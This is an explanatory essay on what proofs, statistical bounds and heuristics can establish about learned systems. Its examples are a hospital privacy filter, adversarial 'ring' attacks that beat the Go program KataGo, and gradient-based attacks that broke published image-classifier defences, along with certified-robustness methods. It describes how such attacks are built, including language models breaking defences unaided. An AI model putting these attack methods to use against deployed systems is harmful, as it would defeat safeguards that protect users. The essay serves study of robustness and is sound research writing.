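# Proof versus heuristics in the safety of learning machines, and how much to stake on heuristics

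## What a proof, a statistical bound and a heuristic each claim

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data rather than from hand-written rules. Spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots are learned systems, as is much of the software in self-driving cars. To prevent unwanted outputs or actions, their makers mostly rely on heuristic methods, which are supported by experience or plausible reasoning but not by proof. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers is one such method. A guarantee is stronger because it is a statement about behaviour that follows by proof from stated assumptions. A statistical bound falls between the two. It is an upper or lower limit on a failure rate that holds, with a stated confidence, for inputs from the same source as the tested ones.

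In ordinary use the word "safe" can mean any of these. A small example helps to keep them apart.

### A filter for confidential records

Suppose a hospital sends thousands of documents a week to insurers, researchers and other clinics, and wants software to check each one first. The software must never release a document that contains a confidential patient record. An older design would use hand-written rules, such as withholding any document in which nine digits appear near the words "patient number". Hsu and Berlin (2026) note in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* that such rules can flag too much harmless text and cope poorly with formats their writers did not foresee. Learned detectors are now widely used instead.

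To build a learned filter, a developer collects many documents, each labeled confidential or harmless. The filter consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with a document's text to produce a score. Training repeatedly compares each document's score with its label and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the two closer. The hospital then sets a threshold, and the filter withholds any document that scores above it.

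De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*. It marks eight kinds of private data in a text, including names, phone numbers and passwords. They offer it as one layer among several and "not as an anonymization or compliance guarantee".

An engineer who reads the hand-written rule can see that it will miss a ten-digit patient number. The 1.5 billion parameters can't be read this way, because no single one of them stands for "patient number" or "withhold". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual result of training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Developers choose the data and the training procedure, then have to run experiments to learn how the model behaves. In one test, Privacy Filter caught 92% of phone numbers when the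 words "This is my home landline number" came before the number, but only 57% when the same words came after it. No one wrote a rule that produces this gap or could have found it by reading the parameters.

Much of a filter's behaviour depends on its training distribution, which is the range of inputs its training data came from and how often each kind occurs. If most of the hospital's training documents were typed letters in English, the filter has had few chances to learn about Turkish discharge notes. An input that is rare in the training distribution, or lies outside it, is a fringe input. On its main benchmark, a large set of synthetic texts in several languages, Privacy Filter caught 98% of the private tokens (words or pieces of words). It caught 79.5% on a collection of legal questions and medical consultations that de Bourcy and colleagues call slightly out of distribution, partly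 because that collection contains unusual account numbers. Further training on a tenth of the new collection's training data raised the figure to 96%, but someone first had to find the weakness and collect examples.

### Four claims after 10,000 clean tests

If the hospital tests its filter on 10,000 confidential documents and the filter withholds every one, four claims might follow, each stronger than the one before.

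| Claim | What it asserts about the filter | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record | No confidential document got through in the tests | A log of the tests and a reliable way to recognise a failure |
| Statistical bound | On documents like these, the failure rate is below a stated limit | Independent tests on a random sample from the source that matters |
| Guarantee | If certain assumptions hold, no confidential document can get through | A precise statement of what must not happen, and a proof |
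| Certainty | No confidential document can get through in the world as it is | Proof that the assumptions themselves are true |

Even the clean record takes some work to establish, because someone has to decide whether a failure occurred. De Bourcy and colleagues had a second model judge whether Privacy Filter's apparent misses were real, and it agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time.

A heuristic method usually comes with a record of few or no failures and a reason to expect that record to continue. The hospital might add a second filter behind the first. If each filter misses one confidential document in 100, and their misses are independent, the pair will miss one in 10,000. But two filters with similar training data will probably miss many of the same documents, so the second will help much less than it would if the misses were independent. Heuristic reasoning is still useful,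 and it may even apply to unusual inputs that the tests didn't cover, as when a developer deliberately trains the filter on strange formats. However, it doesn't provide a defensible number for the failure rate.

### The rule of three

The statistical bound does supply a number, and the calculation behind it is short. Let p be the probability that the filter releases a confidential document picked at random from the source of the tests. The filter passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

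(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, trace it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and medicine has used it since. The approximation works for n above about 30 and is very close for large n. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the exact multiplier for 13,000 trials as 2.9954. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the hospital can put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000.

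In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the same reminder to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. A series of 100 operations without a death is compatible with a death rate of 3%.

The limit is a worst case rather than a best estimate. Here, "95% confidence" means only that a filter with a true failure rate above 3 in 10,000 would pass every test less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower. Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate after n tests without a failure, which for the hospital comes to 4 in 100,000. A buyer comparing two filters might reasonably want that figure, but someone deciding whether a rare disaster is tolerable will want the limit. At 99% confidence the same tests support only a limit of 4.6 in 10,000, and to get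 below one in a million at 95% confidence, the hospital would need three million tests without a failure.

This limit assumes that the tests are independent. Ten thousand documents that differ only in the patient's name are closer to one test than to 10,000. The limit also assumes that the reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, it doubles to 6 in 10,000.

The most important condition is that the documents in use come from the same source as the test sample. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, points out that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If a system in use mostly meets inputs that the training data covered poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large. The rule of three likewise applies only to the source of the test data. Suppose that the filter releases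 every document in one particular foreign format, and that such documents make up one in 50,000 of the source. A random sample of 10,000 will contain none of them about 82% of the time, so the filter will very likely pass. The bound is true, since the failure rate on that source is one in 50,000. Then the hospital takes over a clinic abroad, and the format becomes one document in 100. The failure rate is now at least one in 100, more than thirty times the limit, although nobody has changed the filter.

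Dietterich's remedy is to list the situations the system will face and deliberately gather examples of each, rather than collect whatever data is at hand. That helps with situations someone has thought to list.

### What a proof needs

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. For example, changing up to three characters in a confidential document of 100 characters, with an alphabet of 100 symbols, yields about 157 billion variants. A proof that the filter withholds all of them would cover more cases than any test programme could run. Researchers call this kind of property local robustness, and much of the work on proofs about neural networks (the most common kind of learned system) concerns it.

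A proof requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. One example is "Withhold every variant of this document with up to three altered characters." "Never release a confidential record" is not yet precise enough, because it leaves open what counts as confidential and what counts as a release. For instance, it doesn't settle whether a letter that mentions a rare disease and a small village identifies the patient.

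Even much simpler terms are hard to define. Hsu and Berlin combined 77 public datasets, many of them built to train detectors of personal data, and found that labels could conflict even where the categories matched. For example, a credit card number with only its last four digits showing might count in one dataset and not in another. Hsu and Berlin therefore wrote a detailed definition for each of twelve kinds of identifier and had a language model relabel everything. In one of the two benchmarks they examined, this removed between 59% and 86% of the original positive labels in five categories. One of the removed labels had marked "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number. Two other language models judged a sample of the disputed cases and agreed with the new labels only 68% and 72% of the time. If even passport numbers are this hard to label consistently, a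 definition of "confidential" that a proof could use is some way off. The statistical bound has the same problem, because it relies on a count of failures, which someone has to label.

A specification can also be precise but useless. It is trivial to prove that a filter never releases a confidential record if it withholds everything. The hospital needs a second requirement, that harmless documents get through, which makes the first harder to meet. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, records a related concern that systems built around exaggerated worst cases may become so cautious that they are less safe. A hospital that withholds an allergy note from another clinic protects the patient's privacy but may put the patient's health at risk.

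Given a specification, a program called a verifier can search for a proof and return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as true is true, so one that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if it reports everything true as true. Soundness matters most for safety, because an unsound verifier may approve a dangerous filter, whereas an incomplete one only leaves some questions unsettled.

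Some verifiers also produce a certificate, such as a written-out proof, that can be checked to confirm that the system meets the specification. Checking a proof is usually mechanical and simpler than finding one, which may take enormous computation and clever shortcuts. The hospital can therefore rely on a small checking program without having to trust the person or program that found the proof.

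### Why certainty is never available

A proof about a neural network describes a mathematical object, generally a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The hospital runs its network on a computer, which rounds, so the order of operations matters. In a common number format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0 when worked from left to right, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. The order in which a large network adds its numbers can vary with the hardware and even from run to run. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and unsound for the deployed one. They then built networks that exploit this difference, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

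Better engineering can narrow this gap. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the rounding error within known limits. But the improved proof would still assume that the chip works as its designers describe, that the software on the server is the software the verifier examined, and that documents leave the hospital only through the filter. The last assumption fails if a clerk photographs a document with a phone. If a system acts on its surroundings, the proof also needs a description of them, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a world model. Any proof of an assumption relies on further assumptions, and at some point these rest on observation, such as someone inspecting the chip or watching the exits.

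A guarantee can still be useful. It replaces a broad doubt about what 1.5 billion parameters will do with a list of narrower doubts, some of which are easy to check. Its value depends on what those doubts are. If the assumption that is hardest to check is that the documents in use will resemble the documents in the tests, the proof adds very little to what the rule of three already offers.

### Stakes

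How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes, meaning how much harm one failure can do, how often it can happen, and whether anyone can undo it. Safety engineers already combine harm and frequency, and Dietterich lists assessing the likelihood and severity of each harm as a standard step in their work. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophe in another. The workshop's report adds that a fleet of vehicles with a shared decision-making fault will do more harm than one bad driver.

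The number of documents the filter releases depends on how many pass through it. At the limit of 3 in 10,000, a clinic that filters 100 confidential documents a week would release one or two a year, while a national health service that filters a million a day would release 300 a day. How much of the harm can be undone depends on what the documents contain. If the filter releases a password, the hospital can change it the same day, but it cannot make a diagnosis secret again once an employer has read it. A clean record and a sensible heuristic may therefore be enough to trust the filter with passwords, but even a good statistical bound may not be enough to trust it with diagnoses.

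We can ask what someone showed, under which assumptions, and what people staked on it, whether the subject is a program that plays Go, a controller that steers aircraft apart, or a collider that might in theory destroy the planet.

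## Go programs that misread unusual positions

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Learned systems have dominated the game since 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

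KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, learned mostly by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches ahead by trying sequences of moves and running the network on the resulting positions. Programmers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that the KataGo network they studied plays better than any human when given more than 128 visits per move.

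That network had learned from about 57 million games, and there was some theoretical reason to expect self-play to remove its weaknesses. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo's training only resembles the idealised procedure, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### An opponent trained to find mistakes

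Wang and colleagues trained a second network solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. The researchers let it query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but gave it no access to the parameters. Because a beginner loses every game to KataGo and has little to learn from, they started with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to stronger ones and then increased KataGo's search.

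Training their first opponent took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this opponent got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. The researchers then added a hand-written rule against passing too early, and the opponent lost all 1,600 games against the patched program. The patch also created a new fault, because KataGo could no longer pass in some standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones.

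Training against the patched program produced a different opponent, using 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. This opponent places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The opponent then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

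This opponent beat the unpatched KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and returned to the last position from which it could have won. Given a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

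KataGo can beat professionals, but it can also lose to a program that ordinary amateurs beat. That program played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about the level of a novice.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author whom the Financial Times described as "one level below the top amateur ranking", learned it from the game records. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, which was based on KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that should make a human professional practically unbeatable. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* quotes Pelrine as saying that a human opponent would find the trick "easy to spot".

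A more recent match suggests how much the trick helps. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, became the first person to win a series against KataGo. Shin received two stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), describes a conventional plan in the second game, which was to settle much of the board early and then protect the lead. Shin needed a two-stone head start, while an amateur who knew about rings could win after giving the program nine. The comparison is rough because the programs and conditions differed from those in Pelrine's games.

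### Three defences

KataGo's makers had never designed it to withstand this kind of attack, so a little effort might fix the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent and the opponent then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method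 of judging whether a group is safe that might fail on large groups.

The researchers then trained new opponents against each defended program.

| Defence | Wins by earlier opponents | Wins by new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | None for the original opponent | 91% at 512 visits; 56% against a later version at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | 81% at 512 visits; 42% for another opponent at 65,536 visits |
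| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Most of the new opponents still used rings, with small changes in the shape of the ring or the stones inside it. Humans find these variants about equally easy to handle. The 91% in the first row came from an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, although the rule against repeating a position forbids it. In February 2024, Wu added examples of this mistake and of a new ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues found another ring attack that beat the May version.

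The defences gave some protection. The new opponent that beat the nine-round program 81% of the time at 512 visits won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Stopping any fixed attack also took little computation, and in the nine-round experiment the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But training the opponent that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat, so an attacker facing a finished defence has the easier job.

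The transformer result counts against the idea that convolutional networks cause the problem, although a different design might still help. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer networks so that the program can better account for the whole board. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never encounter the positions it needs to correct its mistakes.

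### Many functions fit the same data

Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo passed too early because the games against their first opponent looked very different from its training games. The opponent's own network, which differed from KataGo's in its training data, predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly, so neural networks can judge such positions.

A small example shows why data matter so much. Suppose a program must learn a rule that turns one number into another, and its training data say that 0 gives 0, 1 gives 1 and 2 gives 2. The obvious rule is f(x) = x. But every rule of the form

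g(x) = x + c × x(x − 1)(x − 2)

fits the data perfectly too, whatever the value of c, because the extra term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3 it gives 3 + 6c, which is 9 if c = 1 and −3 if c = −1. By choosing c, we can get any answer we like at 3. With c = 1, the two rules differ by less than 0.4 everywhere between 0 and 2, but by 720 at x = 10. More data between 0 and 2 would narrow the choice there and still leave it open at 10.

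Training favors some of the rules that fit the data over others, and this bias determines what a network predicts outside the range of the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that when a common type of network is very wide and learns by the usual method of small corrections, its predictions approach a straight line in any direction from the origin. Suppose such a network has learned to square numbers between −3 and 3. If it continues from 3 at the slope the curve has there, it will predict 51 at x = 10 instead of 100. The same bias would give exactly the right answer if the true rule were a straight line. So how well a network extrapolates depends on how well its bias matches the problem, which can't be determined from the training data alone.

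### A limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David and colleagues turned this concern into a mathematical bound in 2010. Call the setting that supplied the training data S, the source, and the new setting T, the target. Let h be the learned system, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be its error rates in the two settings. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ

The error in the new setting is at most the error in the old one plus two further terms. Any two systems that the training procedure could have chosen disagree at some rate in S and at some rate in T, and d is the largest difference between these two rates over all such pairs. Many texts, including *UDALM* (2021), define d as twice this quantity and so write ½d. Pairs like the rules f and g above, which agree on all the training data but disagree at 3, make d large.

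The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, ε_S plus ε_T, that any available system could achieve. If no single system can do well in both settings, λ is large.

To prove the bound, let h* be the system that achieves λ. In the new setting T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most d higher than in S, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

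The hospital that takes over a clinic abroad can measure ε_S by testing its filter on labeled documents at home. Once documents from the clinic arrive, it can estimate d without labeling them, although finding the largest difference over all pairs may be hard. But it can't measure λ in advance, because that requires correct labels from the new setting. If foreign law treats some documents as confidential and home law doesn't, λ may be large even when the documents look identical. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) concludes that if λ is large, "we cannot hope for a successful domain adaptation". Users of the bound generally have to assume that λ is small.

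In Go, λ is probably less of a problem. The rules are the same in every game, and the defended versions of KataGo show that one network can play well and handle the ring attacks it has trained on. The problem is d, because the opponent picks the new setting after KataGo's training ends and can pick one where plausible networks disagree badly. If d is close to 1, the bound permits an error rate of 100%.

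### Every fringe input, or only some

The argument so far doesn't establish that learned systems will misread unusual inputs. The bound is an upper limit, so a large value leaves room for errors but doesn't show that they will occur. Similarly, many rules fit the data, but that doesn't mean training will pick a bad one.

There is also evidence against the strong claim. Wang and colleagues tried several crude strategies against KataGo that should produce strange positions, such as playing random legal moves, playing only near the edge or copying KataGo's moves in mirror image. Without search, KataGo had some trouble, and the edge strategy won 45% of the games in which KataGo played black. But when KataGo searched with only four visits per move, none of the strategies worked well. Wang and colleagues needed about a million training games to find a kind of strangeness that reliably beat KataGo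 with search.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a more general pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions often moved towards a constant, which was often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. The pattern appeared on eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers.

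Tame behaviour of this kind can still be harmful. Suppose one in ten of the hospital's training documents is confidential. The best blind guess is then a 10% chance that any document is confidential, and a filter that withholds only documents above 50% will release everything it doesn't recognise. The hospital could instead train the filter to choose between releasing and withholding, with a penalty of 1 point for withholding a harmless document and 20 for leaking a confidential one. Releasing everything would average 0.1 × 20 = 2 points per document and withholding everything only 0.9, so the best blind choice is to withhold. Kang and colleagues propose using the pattern this way to make systems cautious with unfamiliar inputs. It seems a good heuristic, particularly where a cautious option exists, but the pattern has exceptions.

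KataGo appears not to fall back on the best blind guess when a position is unusual. That guess would be around 50%, because each side wins about half the time in self-play, yet KataGo was more than 99% sure of winning games that it was about to lose. Perhaps the ring positions were not strange enough to make it fall back, since most of the board looks fairly ordinary and KataGo really would be winning if the ring were safe.

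The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that a learned system will probably misread some fringe inputs, and that its makers won't know which. This is enough to cause trouble when someone searches for those inputs, as Wang and colleagues did, and as people do when they make tiny changes to images to fool classifiers. When nobody is searching, as when a self-driving car meets an odd scene on the road, the danger depends on how often such inputs turn up by chance.

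### Can a system notice that an input is unfamiliar?

If KataGo could detect that a position was unlike its training games, it could search longer or play safe. The hospital's filter could pass an unfamiliar document to a person. Researchers call this kind of check out-of-distribution detection. It often works reasonably well in practice but is harder to guarantee, because the detector is trained only on familiar examples and must then recognise kinds of input that were not among them.

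Fang and colleagues studied when a learner can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), includes a result for the favourable case in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Even then, under the theorem's conditions, a learner can succeed across all such situations only if it can choose from practically every function there is. The proof shows that if some function is missing, there is a situation in which the learner can be perfect on familiar inputs but must make mistakes on unfamiliar ones. A real network has a fixed size and can't represent every function on a large set of inputs.

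Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory "highly pessimistic". It is pessimistic partly because it requires uniform learnability, which means that one fixed number of training examples must be enough in every situation. If the number may vary with the situation, OOD detection becomes learnable in several cases where it was impossible, and Garov and Chaudhuri give algorithms for them. This is progress, but it may not help a developer who has to decide whether the data are sufficient, because the number needed can depend on facts the developer doesn't have.

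The Go experiments show the same difficulty in practice. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal signals on a ring position and on a nearly identical one with the ring broken. A few signals in one layer of the network differed clearly, so it might be possible to build an alarm from them. But the researchers knew where to look only because they already had the ring attack.

### What a lost game costs

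KataGo had been public for about three years when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and to analyse games, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. A hospital might collect the same kind of clean record for its filter. A statistical bound from self-play would have looked even better. If a fault never appeared in 57 million games, the rule of three would put its frequency below about one in 19 million, but that bound would apply only to self-play and not to games against an opponent that builds rings.

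Only the result was at stake in these games, so researchers could let KataGo lose thousands of times, publish the method, put the winning program on a public server and give the game records to KataGo's developer. They also didn't have to ask whether their test resembled real use, because a game of Go played in an experiment is a real game. Few other learned systems are so easy to study, since a test of a driving or medical system usually has to imitate the situation in which a failure would hurt someone.

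## Image classifiers: defences that seemed to work and defences with proofs

To beat KataGo, Wang and colleagues had to steer it into positions that rarely arise in its own games. An image classifier can fail on inputs much closer to its training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a learned system go wrong. It is still a fringe input, because such alterations hardly ever arise by chance, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that finding them takes fairly little computation.

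Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the most common test, the attacker may change each number by up to 8 in either direction. That allows up to 17^3072 variants of one photograph, a number with about 3,780 digits, so nobody can try them all.

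Attackers therefore search by computing the gradient, which gives for each of the 3,072 numbers how fast the network's error would grow if that number rose slightly. They shift every number a little in the direction that increases the error, compute the gradient again and repeat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000 such steps. An ordinary network that correctly classifies 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images misclassifies almost all of them once they have been altered this way.

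### How the published defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None came with a proof, but the inventors of each argued that it would hold against an attacker who knew the whole network. Seven of the nine worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, whether or not their inventors intended this. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the inventors' limits on how much an image could be altered.

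One of the six defences, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it has no usable gradient. Its inventors tested it against an attack designed for it and measured 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its inventors had dismissed an attack covering many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices, and their attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

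The original tests missed all this because they measured only whether a particular search succeeded. When it failed, the inventors concluded that there was little to find, but the search had been following a bad gradient. There were already signs of this in some of the published figures. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, scored 80% against direct attack but only 67% against images made to fool a different network. An attacker who can see the network should do at least as well as one who can't, so the direct attack must have been weak. A better direct attack reduced the score to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

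The pattern continued with newer defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen of them, even though their inventors had tried attacks tailored to each one. *RobustBench*, a public ranking, now tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that in almost every case found lower accuracy than the original publication had reported. Even so, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a later defence whose gradient was again misleading, a problem for which two existing tests would have given strong evidence.

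Tramèr and colleagues thought that tailored attacks could not be automated. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without human help. One model broke 13% of the real defences, and a stronger one broke 21%. A defence can remain unbroken partly because attacking it takes expert work, and that protection is probably shrinking.

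### A proof from random noise

A proof would hold even against attacks nobody has thought of, but exact proofs about a whole network become impractical as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because its proof is about a vote among the network's classifications of noisy copies of the image. Other researchers had already proposed the method when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee it can give without further knowledge of the network.

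One defence makes many copies of an image whose colour values run from 0 to 1, and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy. An ordinary network classifies each copy, and the most common class is the answer. A small change to the original image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much.

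Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy lands in the winning class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every alteration smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations from the mean. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

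The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose we know only the network's p_A, and an attacker shifts the image by a distance s. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst network for this shift divides the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. In that network, the winning class keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ) of the vote, where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. This share stays above one half as long as s is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 1.16. Since the worst network gives the same answer after any shift smaller than this, so does every other network with the same p_A.

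A radius of 1.16 protects against an attacker who changes one colour value from 0 to 255, 100 values by about 30 each, or 1,000 values by about 9 each. If the attacker changes every value equally, it protects against changes of about 5 per value in a CIFAR-10 image and less than 1 in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The noise used to provide this protection is far larger, with a standard deviation of about 128 per value, and the network has to recognise images despite it.

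Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence. If the network assigns all 100,000 to that class, the same reasoning as in the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7 in 100,000 on the share of copies it would classify differently. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius they could certify this way is 1.9.

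The certificate's guarantee therefore rests on a statistical bound. This bound is more secure than the one for the hospital's filter because the person who certifies the image also generates the noise, so the tests are sure to come from the right source.

Smoothing was the first method to give certificates on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues' classifiers were correct and certified on 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

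A network's Lipschitz constant can also provide certificates, without sampling. A network has Lipschitz constant L if an alteration of size s can never change its output scores by more than L × s. If the highest score leads the next by m, no alteration smaller than m/(√2 × L) can change the answer. Brau and colleagues explain that the simple estimate of L for an ordinary network is so large that this guarantee covers only tiny alterations. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constants are at most 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters, so certificates are no longer limited to small networks.

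### The price of a proof

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed change to the image will alter its answer. The table gives the best recent figures for CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8. The figures for the first two networks come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and those for the certified networks come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

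| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under strong attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best undefended | 99.5% | Near 0% for ordinary networks | None |
| Best adversarially trained | 93.6% | 75.3% | None reported |
| SortNet, a specialised design | 54.8% | At least 40.4% | 40.4% |
| AD-CERT, the best standard design | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

Some of the gap between the second row and the last two arises because the adversarially trained network is much larger than AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues also made a fairer comparison between two networks with the same seven-layer design. One had only adversarial training and reached 73.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 42.0% under attack. A verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds failed to certify any of the first ten images for this network. The other, AD-CERT, learned partly from the first network's answers and partly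 from a penalty that kept the calculated range of its outputs narrow. This training made proofs possible but lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on unaltered images and about 5 under attack.

The adversarially trained network may well be more robust than AD-CERT, but nobody can prove it.

Networks lose less accuracy when the proofs cover smaller alterations. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports two ways of training one type of network on CIFAR-10. One gave 91.5% accuracy on unaltered images, and the other gave 74%, with a certified accuracy of 64.3%. For the kind of alteration that smoothing covers, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 85.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75.

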